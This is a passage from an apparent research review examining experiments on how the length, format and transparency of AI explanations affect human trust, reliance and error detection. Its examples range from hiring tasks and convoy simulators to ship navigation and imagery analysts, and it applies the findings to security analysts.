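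People took 1.9 times as long to make the final decision with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. The chart and the text also made them much more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. With the text, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). People with experience switched in 37% of cases when it was wrong and 51% when it was right.

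A weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance for the groups with highlights or no explanation, which took part first, while the chart and text groups took part later and used a real model. The formats also differed in length, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more words from the effect of using words at all. After reading the explanations, participants were right in 72% of cases, about the same as the AI alone.

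### Following the AI into a mistake

Other recent work also finds that explanations can persuade people without helping them judge. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with three styles of explanation written by a language model. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They responded most slowly with the most persuasive style, and the total delay was longer than recorded because timing started only after the full text had appeared.

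Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied how the same explanation can both help and harm. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after an AI gave its answer. About half also saw which features had influenced the AI. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result.

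The researchers then estimated how these perceptions related to switching from a right answer to a wrong one. After controlling for trust and responsibility, they found that people who saw the AI as more transparent made this mistake less often (a coefficient of −0.26). But these people also tended to think the AI competent and to hold it responsible, and both views were associated with making the mistake more often (+0.21 and +0.22). Overall, people who saw the AI as more transparent made the mistake more often (+0.17).

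This is a plausible account of how an explanation could make people both more critical and more deferential, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's perceptions of the AI. A person who had already followed the AI several times might later describe it as competent to justify those choices. The direct comparison gives much weaker support, since the correlation between receiving an explanation and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The AI was also right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, so its advice was no more accurate than random guessing. The experiment varied the amount of explanation only by giving people an explanation or none.

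### Did a middle amount improve reliance?

| Study | What varied | Levels | Result at a middle amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Amount: no weights, two or eight | 3, roughly | No more accurate than no weights |
| Kizilcec | Amount and kind of information | 3 | Highest reported trust, among disappointed learners only |
| Altintas and colleagues | Amount and kind of information | 3 in order, plus "how" alone | Good advice adopted about as often as with no explanation |
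| Nizette and colleagues | Amount, and who opens it | 2 of each | None tested |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Presence, format and ease of checking | Up to 5 designs | No scale of amount |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Timing and access | 5 AI designs, plus no AI | No scale of amount |
| Spillner and colleagues | Presence and format, with length | 3 formats, plus none | No clean scale of amount |
| Matschak and colleagues | Presence | 2 | None tested |

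None of these experiments shows that reliance is best at an intermediate level of detail. Kizilcec found a peak at that level, but in reported trust, which the bread-shop experiment shows can differ greatly from behaviour. The apartment and bread-shop experiments both found that the fullest explanation did harm, but neither found that a moderate one helped. If detail only does harm, the least detail is best, which is not what Rastogi and colleagues claim about analysts.

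Extra detail did help in the maze experiments and in the comparison of partial with complete solutions, where the explanation helped people check the answer. In the apartment and bread-shop experiments, the explanation described how the model worked. The rising and falling sides of the supposed curve therefore come from different kinds of information in different tasks. Showing that they form a single hump-shaped curve would require an experiment that found both with the same kind of information.

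## Experiments that vary how much reasoning a language model shows

A language model can support the same phishing verdict with one sentence or ten paragraphs of ordinary prose. Researchers can therefore change the length of an explanation without changing the system behind it, which is harder to do with factor weights. The prose is also fluent whether or not the answer is right.

A model's explanation does not have to describe how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, define an explanation as the supporting detail in a response, which gives reasons why the answer is correct. Those may not be the reasons the model produced it. Steyvers and colleagues first recorded a model's most probable answer to each multiple-choice question, then prompted the model to explain that answer. Other systems write out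 *reasoning*, the steps they take through a problem, before they answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, cite research in which changing a model's written rationale did not change its prediction.

Kim and colleagues note that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations, and that developers often train language models on people's preferences. The usual length of a model's explanation may therefore reflect what people like, which is not always what helps them decide.

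### Brief and extensive reasoning in a hiring task

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, each with scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw the recommendation without reasoning, another saw it with brief reasoning, and a third saw it with extensive reasoning.

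For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this score. They had designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the score and less accurate than people with it. An analyst who knows that a supplier has just changed its domain may similarly have information that the AI lacks.

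| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the extra score | Agreement with the extra score | Accuracy gain from the extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When participants had the extra score, showing them brief reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4.0 percentage points. Extensive reasoning raised it by another 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

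Both groups that saw reasoning also gained significantly less accuracy from the extra score than the group that saw none. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning led people to trust the AI when they should have used their own knowledge. That is probably right, but they also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy without the score, so part of the smaller gain could come from a higher starting point. The agreement figures can't settle this, because they combine right and wrong recommendations.

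The effect of length on accuracy is also less certain than its effect on agreement. The published p-values imply a standard error of about one percentage point for differences in gain, so the 1.2-point gap between brief and extensive reasoning is compatible with either no effect of length or a loss of about three points.

Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to show, so the researchers had the model condense it. They asked for three separate reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version, and only the first line of reasoning that reached it in the brief version. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a model's reasoning might help people judge its accuracy because it contains self-checks and signs of doubt. A prompt that asks for three supporting reasons is likely to remove most of those. The experiment therefore tested the effect of showing people more arguments for the same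 conclusion. Such text resembles the tidy summaries in commercial products but not a raw record of the model's work.

Participants may not have read much of the extra text. In the published example, the brief version has about 60 words and the extensive one about 175, and both open with the same paragraph. The words appeared at 20 per second, several times faster than most people read. Someone who read the opening paragraph and skipped to the decision would have read the same thing in either group.

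The display also prevents a clean measurement of delay, because decision times partly reflect the software's pace. Participants could not decide until the text had finished appearing, and a five-second countdown blocked the buttons at each stage. The extensive group had to wait longer than the other two. Those who saw no reasoning watched a spinner for as long as the brief text took to appear, so waiting time could not explain the difference in agreement between the no-reasoning and brief groups.

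### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer explanations raised confidence without any gain in accuracy. In the part of their research that varied length, each of 179 people saw answers from one of three models, all now several generations old. The answers were to either trivia questions or multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level. The explanations came in three lengths and three degrees of certainty, from doubtful to confident. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

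Both this result and that of Chen and colleagues may be correct, because Steyvers and colleagues recorded a probability, whereas Chen and colleagues recorded a choice between hiring and not hiring. If a longer explanation raises someone's confidence in the AI from 70% to 80%, the probability changes but the choice probably does not. The extra confidence could still matter for an analyst if it determines whether she opens the registration record before accepting the verdict.

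Participants in the hiring task also saw only one length of reasoning throughout, so they could not compare lengths. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length from question to question, which may have made long explanations seem more careful by contrast. Security analysts would be closer to the participants in that study if their software wrote more about some alerts than others.

Participants also differed in how much they knew. Steyvers and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that people without specialist training answer little better than by guessing, so most participants had to judge the answer by its explanation. In the hiring task, participants had studied past cases and committed to a decision before they saw the AI's text. If people treat length as a sign of competence mainly when they can't assess the content, this would explain why length influenced them more on the exam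 questions than in the hiring task. It would also suggest that newcomers to a security team are more susceptible to the effect than experienced members.

Steyvers and colleagues had more success when they opened the explanation with a few words expressing low, medium or high confidence, matched to the model's internal probability. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The wording helped because it tended to differ between right and wrong answers, whereas extra length did not.

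### Adding layers for two artificial raters

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also added explanatory material in layers, much like the four levels of the phishing alert. Raters saw forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, judged how large the error in each was likely to be, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Every version included the forecast and the input data. Some added factor weights, statistics on the model's past accuracy, or both, and the fullest version included both and a written explanation of up to 200 words.

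| Added to the forecast and input data | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8% | 3.46 | −0.31 |
| Factor weights | 38.3% | 3.49 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy statistics | 39.2% | 3.48 | +0.05 |
| Weights and statistics | 41.7% | 3.83 | −0.03 |
| Weights, statistics and written explanation | 39.2% | 3.90 | +0.04 |

The 720 judgements all came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. The results show how these two models responded to a range of forecasts. They can help researchers decide what to test on people, but they are not evidence of how analysts would react.

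Confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, and confidence in right answers rose from 3.14 to 3.94, while accuracy did not change significantly. Because confidence rose more for right answers, one measure of calibration, *Somers' D*, improved from −0.31 to close to zero. Somers' D runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when higher confidence tends to go with right answers, so the initial score means that the raters tended to be more confident when they were wrong. With the fullest explanation, their confidence was still almost useless as a guide to whether their answers were right.

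Most of the rise came from the combination of weights and statistics. The written explanation added only 0.07 to confidence in wrong answers, and its effect on overall confidence was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, the researchers gave some raters an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.90 with the mismatched text and 3.95 with the matching text. Lukassen and colleagues infer that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is borderline, because the difference between mismatched text and no text narrowly missed significance.

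In their last experiment, they altered the household's recent consumption figures so that the data made no sense for the season, then asked the raters whether each forecast was reliable. The raters called 30% of these forecasts unreliable without a written explanation, but only 15% with one. With an explanation, they also accepted slightly more of the sound forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95.0%. These figures give a *d′* of 1.12 without the explanation and 1.08 with it, so the text hardly changed the raters' ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones and mainly made them more willing to call any forecast reliable.

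Hong and Roth found a clearer benefit, but for a different task. They showed raters a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. The raters, both people and language models, predicted better when they could also read an explanation of the first answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over a justification written after the answer. The weaker of two AI raters improved by an average of 30.2 percentage points with reasoning and 31.5 with a justification. The stronger one improved by 14.9 and 15.6 points, respectively. Predicting a model's answers is a different skill from spotting its mistakes, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

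### Flawed steps and confident wording

Other experiments changed what the text said, or how it said it, while keeping its length roughly constant. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people a picture, a description of a social situation and a language model's moral judgement of it, with reasoning. In some cases the reasoning was sound, and in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

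Participants reported an error in 69% of the contradictory texts and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none. Participants were told to look for errors, so people reading an explanation at work might notice fewer.

Missing steps are especially relevant to length because a short explanation has to leave something out. The one-line reason for the phishing verdict mentions the new domain but might omit that the supplier announced the change last week. A longer explanation could include the announcement, but it could also run to several paragraphs and still omit it. When Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models, missing steps were the most common flaw, occurring in about 56% to 68% of the texts.

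People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. The researchers did not control who noticed the error, so people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for mistakes. Still, the figures fit the idea that a flaw lowers trust only if the reader notices it.

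The researchers also varied the tone by changing individual words, such as replacing "might" with "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts and 40.5% of confident ones, but their reported trust barely changed.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, which found more reliance but no gain in accuracy, varied style more strongly. Its explanations were plain, persuasive, or full of propaganda and logical fallacies. Average word counts were similar across the styles, so length is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Reliance was highest with the plain style and fell as the text became more persuasive. The researchers suspect that people found the propaganda unconvincing.

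Reliance rose and then fell as the model showed more reasoning. Accuracy was no better where reliance peaked, so the most relied-on explanation was not the best one. As in the hiring task, adding an explanation changed behaviour more than strengthening it did.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Kim and colleagues looked for features that affect right and wrong answers differently. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

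Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. The experiment only compared answers with and without each feature, so it does not show how many sources or how long an explanation would be best.

It is not clear why the sources worked, because people opened at least one of them only 22% to 28% of the time, according to Warren and colleagues' later account of the experiment. A minority of people may have checked, and some of them found that the source did not support the answer. This is more likely than the links having only made the answers look credible, which should have increased reliance on wrong answers too.

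Contradictions within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, even compared with giving no explanation. This finding is more tentative because the contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. It suggests that editing a model's reasoning into a smooth summary may remove contradictions that would have helped readers doubt a wrong answer.

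In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. The researchers matched the length of the two explanations for each claim.

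| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The researchers detected no effect of explanation type on reliance, but people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. They may have saved time by reading a good summary, since their decisions were not detectably worse. The danger is that people could also skip the evidence when the explanation misrepresents it. Participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot the AI's mistakes, which they could do only if they opened the evidence.

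The experiment shows that people will consult evidence when it is close at hand. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, compared with the modest share who followed links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A security centre that wants analysts to check the registration record might therefore do better to put it beside the verdict than to write a longer description of it. Because everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment does not show how much the evidence improved decisions.

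The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the correlation of 0.43 it reports between ratings and behaviour comes from the same 208 people and is not separate evidence.

### Expert players with AI partners

Most of these participants were members of the public, with little experience of the task or the system. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer.

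The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of their two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%. The teams made few reliance errors. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the relevant cases and failed to adopt a right answer in 3.9%. As the tournament went on, they also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed. Expertise and repeated feedback may therefore protect people from some of the over-reliance that short online experiments find.

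The players were much less careful when an agent repeated their own mistake. If one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. An observer also coded the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Agreement between the agents accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and explanations for only 4.4%, though players may have used explanations without saying so.

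Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation, from its length to the quality of its reasoning. Understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were good predictors of whether the agent was right. Players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the text contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Whether the explanation tied its answer to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited such evidence. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so the explanations with the best citations may have come from the best agents or accompanied the easiest questions.

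## Simulator experiments with operators supervising automated systems

Most participants in the experiments described so far answered one question at a time, with no other work waiting. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, create conditions closer to an analyst's shift by putting people in charge of simulated convoys, drones, ships and cars. A late decision in these jobs can be as bad as a wrong one, so the researchers usually record response times as well as accuracy. Many also add information in a set order, which makes their results useful for studying explanation detail.

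### Levels of transparency

The order often comes from the *Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each of these:

- Level 1 gives the system's goals and plans.
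- Level 2 adds its reasons.
- Level 3 adds the outcomes it expects, including how likely they are and what is uncertain.

For the phishing email, level 1 would be a plan to delete the message from all inboxes. Level 2 would add that the sender's domain imitates a supplier's. Level 3 might add that the attacker could otherwise use the stolen password, and that the system is 93% confident in its verdict.

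Each level includes the ones below it and adds a different kind of information, so the amount and kind of information change together, as they do across the four levels of the phishing alert. Designers also adapt the model to each task, so level 3 in one experiment may have little in common with level 3 in another.

### The convoy experiments

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, varied how much of a software agent's reasoning people saw while they supervised a convoy of three vehicles. The 60 participants in the first experiment, whose average age was 21, each completed three half-hour missions in a simulated city. When a danger appeared on the map, the agent, called RoboLeader, suggested a different route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Six of RoboLeader's 18 suggestions were wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, read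 messages that arrived about every 30 seconds, and answered questions from their commander.

One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. The versions differ only in how much reasoning they give, so they do not correspond to the three SAT levels.

The second experiment had 60 new participants, and the map now showed dangers on the suggested route as well as the original one. RoboLeader's reasons covered all of these dangers and marked each as high, medium or low in importance. The fullest version also gave the time each danger was reported.

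| Route information and explanation | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time (seconds) | Reported trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less: no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 58.6 |
| Less: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 54.4 |
| Less: reason and report time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 61.6 |
| More: no reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 51.0 |
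| More: reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 51.8 |
| More: reasons and report times | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, over-reliance was lowest at the middle level of explanation. Participants accepted 54% of wrong suggestions when given no reason, 19% when given a reason, and 44% when given a reason and a report time. Both the fall and the rise were statistically significant. This is the clearest sign in any experiment discussed so far that a middle level of detail works best, and it appears in behaviour, not only in reported trust. The evidence is weaker for correct decisions overall. The gain from adding a reason narrowly missed significance, and the drop after adding the report time could easily be due to chance.

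A rough calculation from the group averages puts *d′*, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, at about 1.4 with no reason, 2.2 with a reason and 1.7 with the report time. The reason therefore seems to have improved people's judgement, not just made them more suspicious. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already described an experiment with the same design and pattern of results. It is apparently the same experiment, so the two publications should not count as separate evidence.

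Reported trust followed the opposite pattern to the Trust-Explainability curve. It was lowest at the middle level, where people relied on RoboLeader most appropriately. When people also saw the report time, their trust was significantly higher, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

In the second experiment, the explanations had no significant effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions, how often they decided correctly, or their trust. Participants accepted few wrong suggestions even when given no reason, which left less room for improvement. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra map information reduced over-reliance, but participants also rejected far more correct suggestions than participants in the first experiment did. Their *d′* was about 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3 at the three levels of explanation. The researchers acknowledge that showing two dangers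 on the suggested route and one on the original gave people more reasons to reject the suggestion.

### Too much information or the wrong information?

Wright and colleagues had predicted that the fullest explanation would overload people. In a separate analysis of eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), they concluded that it probably had overloaded them, because of the "amount and/or type of information". Too much information calls for a shorter explanation, whereas the wrong type could call for a clearer one of the same length.

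The amount of explanation is unlikely to have caused the problem in the first experiment, because the fullest version added only a report time to a one-line message. Participants who saw that version did not report a higher overall workload, and they felt less time pressure than those who saw only the reason. They also scored higher on questions about their surroundings. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants may have neglected the route decisions to watch the cameras. If so, they had attention to spare and were probably not overloaded.

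A better explanation is that participants did not know how to use the report time, since the researchers had told them only what it meant. One person might distrust a six-hour-old report, while another might take any precise time as a sign that RoboLeader was well informed. The second reaction would fit the higher trust scores.

The second experiment offers a weak test of the two accounts. Its fullest messages were much longer, with several dangers, weights and times, so overload should have caused more harm there. Instead, adding report times raised wrong acceptances by 0.6, compared with 1.5 in the first experiment. However, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the extra map information could have hidden some of the harm.

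Decision times are also inconclusive. Wright and colleagues treat a quick wrong acceptance as a sign of complacency and a slow one as a sign of difficulty combining the information. But in the first experiment, people accepted the fewest wrong suggestions at the middle level, where they also took the least time to accept them (6.1 seconds, compared with about 8 at the other two levels). Someone who understood the reason and found it convincing could also accept a wrong suggestion quickly.

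The published times also need care because two tables disagree. One gives averages of 3.0 to 3.8 seconds for all responses to wrong suggestions in the first experiment, although the separate averages for correct and incorrect responses are both above six seconds. A later table gives 7.6, 7.2 and 7.9 seconds. These figures are more plausible and show almost no delay from the explanations.

### Choosing a vehicle with automated advice

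Adding much more detail can improve judgement if people can use it to check the advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice.

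Everyone did half the missions with a low-transparency display, which showed the importance the software assigned to each factor. In the other half, they also saw bar graphs of its calculations. If the software had left out the rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless error, so people could not simply reject the advice whenever they noticed a mistake.

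With the graphs, participants told right advice from wrong more accurately, made correct decisions faster, and reported less workload and more trust. Three graphs contain far more information than a report time, so this is evidence against a general rule that more detail causes delay or overload.

But participants improved by accepting more correct advice. They rejected wrong advice no more often than before, even though the graphs contained the information they needed to spot the errors. A missing symbol is harder to notice than a route through a wall in the maze experiments, and a graph full of correct calculations may make the software look competent. In a security centre, a similar improvement could save time on false alarms without catching any more missed attacks.

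Tatasciore and colleagues also gave about half the participants the software's confidence rating for each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The ratings had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although participants did use them. When the rating was only "somewhat confident", they took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly.

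This makes sense because 60% is still better than even odds, so a person who knows nothing else should accept the advice at either level of confidence. The lower figure is useful only if it prompts a check that can reveal an error. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which pilots made better use of advice about ice on their aircraft when they saw the system's confidence. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so simply rejecting it would have improved accuracy.

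*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with three amounts of information. The 142 participants saw no graphs, graphs of the final scores, or graphs that also showed how the software had calculated the scores. Each person did half the missions with recommendations and half without. With more information, participants decided faster and reported less workload, but their choice of vehicle improved significantly only when they also received a recommendation. These results support giving more information, with no sign that the middle amount worked best.

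The recommendations themselves made decisions faster and more accurate, but made people worse at judging whether the information on the screen was correct. Gegoff and colleagues infer that people examine information more closely when they have to reach their own decision. An analyst might therefore read the same timeline more carefully before seeing the phishing verdict than after.

### Ships and self-driving cars

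The clearest evidence of delay comes from ship navigation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret a system that plans how to avoid collisions and running aground. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, half of them complex, with four levels of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

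Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning in heavy traffic. However, they took longer to understand its decisions and plans when its reasoning was on the screen. A workload questionnaire alone would not have detected this delay. A few more seconds may be harmless on the open sea but dangerous when two ships are close.

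Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found that extra layers of information improved some kinds of awareness among navigators but not others. They also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. Because the navigators' task was to understand the system, the results show how awareness and speed changed. They don't show whether explanations helped people reject wrong advice, and better awareness may not lead to better decisions.

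Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested a simpler kind of explanation in a collision-avoidance task. Before the task, they told some participants which features of the situation the decision aid used, and these participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help, as in Tatasciore and colleagues' study.

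People read the first explanation only once, so it adds no reading time to each decision. A security centre could similarly teach analysts once which features the phishing system examines, instead of repeating them in every alert. Higher compliance improves performance when most advice is right, but it does not show that people got better at spotting errors. Pharmer and colleagues also found fairly weak correlations between trust and compliance in both experiments, which is another reason not to treat a trust score as a measure of reliance.

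In cars, a moderate amount of information had some advantages. *When more is less* (2025) tested 48 people in partly automated cars, which drive themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over. Each participant had an in-car assistant with low, medium or high transparency, and used both a reliable and an unreliable version. Participants with medium transparency reported more trust based on their judgement of the system, had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation, but only when the assistant was reliable.

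This resembles the hump-shaped relationship that Rastogi and colleagues proposed for analysts, except that the best amount of explanation may depend on how reliable the system is. If so, a software update could change that amount. Higher trust and awareness do not show that trust was better calibrated, and each level had only about 16 participants. People also took longer to take over from the reliable assistant than from the unreliable one, which shows how a trusted system can leave its user less ready to act.

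### Averages across experiments

Reviews of this research disagree about how much transparency helps. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several, including Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, as evidence that transparency can help people rely on automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

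Transparency can have an effect even when studies find no average improvement. Some displays reveal errors and others add details that people do not know how to use, so the average over both could be near zero. The average difference between more and less transparency also cannot show which amount is best, because performance may rise and then fall as transparency increases.

### Time pressure and competing tasks

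Simulators let researchers measure how an explanation affects a person's other tasks. In the second convoy experiment, participants made about as many correct route decisions with report times as without them, but they spotted an average of 40 threats on the cameras instead of 48. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, the longer explanation hurt performance on a different task. An experiment that presents one alert at a time would not show a similar effect on analysts, such as failing to notice a second attack.

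However, the convoy simulator put participants under less time pressure than a real queue would. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they decided. They could read for another minute without the convoy reaching the danger or new messages piling up. The recorded decision times therefore show how long people chose to take when much of the delay had no consequences.

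*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* tested how well participants chose between vehicles when they had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter deadline made them less accurate and raised their workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from having less time. A detailed explanation may therefore be worth showing to analysts who are short of time, but it may be a poor substitute for adding another analyst to the shift.

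In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people checked the automated advice more on high-risk missions and were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. Greater transparency reduced checking and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk missions, without making their decisions more accurate. Less checking is a gain if the checks were unnecessary, but it could be a warning sign in a security centre where wrong advice is rare and very harmful.

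### From simulators to security analysts

Apart from the navigators, most participants in the larger experiments were students who had learned the task that day. An experienced analyst might know at once what a report time implies, or recognise an attack without reading the reason. Novices also differ in how much they gain from an explanation. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that greater transparency improved the accuracy of reliance only for people with better control of their attention. The best amount of explanation could therefore vary within an analyst tier as well as between tiers.

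The advice in these simulators was also wrong unusually often. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions and a quarter of the vehicle recommendations were wrong, which gave people good reason to keep checking. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable system but not from a highly reliable one. If an analyst's software is right 95% of the time, a detailed explanation may therefore do less to help the analyst reject wrong advice than the convoy results suggest.

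In the vehicle tasks, participants learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. A Tier-1 analyst who dismisses a real attack may find out weeks later or never, so they have little chance to learn which explanations to trust. Participants also had the information needed to check the advice on the same screen, whereas an analyst may have to search several systems or ask a colleague for access.

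None of these experiments compared roles. The participants in the convoy experiments all had the same job, as did those who chose between vehicles. If a middle level of detail worked best for one group, that result cannot show that another group would need a different level. Testing that would require people with different jobs to judge the same advice at several levels of detail.

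## Experiments with working analysts and clinicians

Some researchers have tested explanations on people who do similar work for a living. Professionals are hard to recruit, so most of these experiments are small. Several also leave out figures needed to interpret the results.

### Imagery analysts and a table of statistics

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) varied how detailed an AI's explanations were for people who work in US intelligence. In one experiment, he asked 75 imagery analysts to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. A simulated AI gave a count for each image, which the analysts could use or ignore.

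In the "low explainability" version, the AI gave a single number. The "high explainability" version was a table of output from six statistical models, with coefficients for features such as shadows and camera angle. To identify the estimate the AI recommended, analysts had to find the model with the lowest values on two measures of fit. In the published example, the six estimates ranged from 4 to 26 sedans. Hood had invented this output and set the recommendations at random around the true count.

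Analysts who saw the table miscounted by an average of 3.94 sedans, compared with 6.06 for those who saw only a number (p = 0.03). Hood reports an effect of 3.35 standard deviations, but he appears to have divided by the standard error instead of the standard deviation. The test result implies an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the true difference in average error could plausibly be from 0.3 to 3.9 sedans.

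The table did not detectably change how closely analysts followed the AI. Their counts differed from its recommendation by 5.0 sedans on average with the table and 6.0 without it (p = 0.26). They may have counted more carefully for reasons that had little to do with understanding the models. One is that six estimates that far apart are a strong hint that the AI is unsure. Having to search for the recommendation may also have made analysts think, like the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The statistics did little to help analysts check the count because they did not show which cars the AI had counted.

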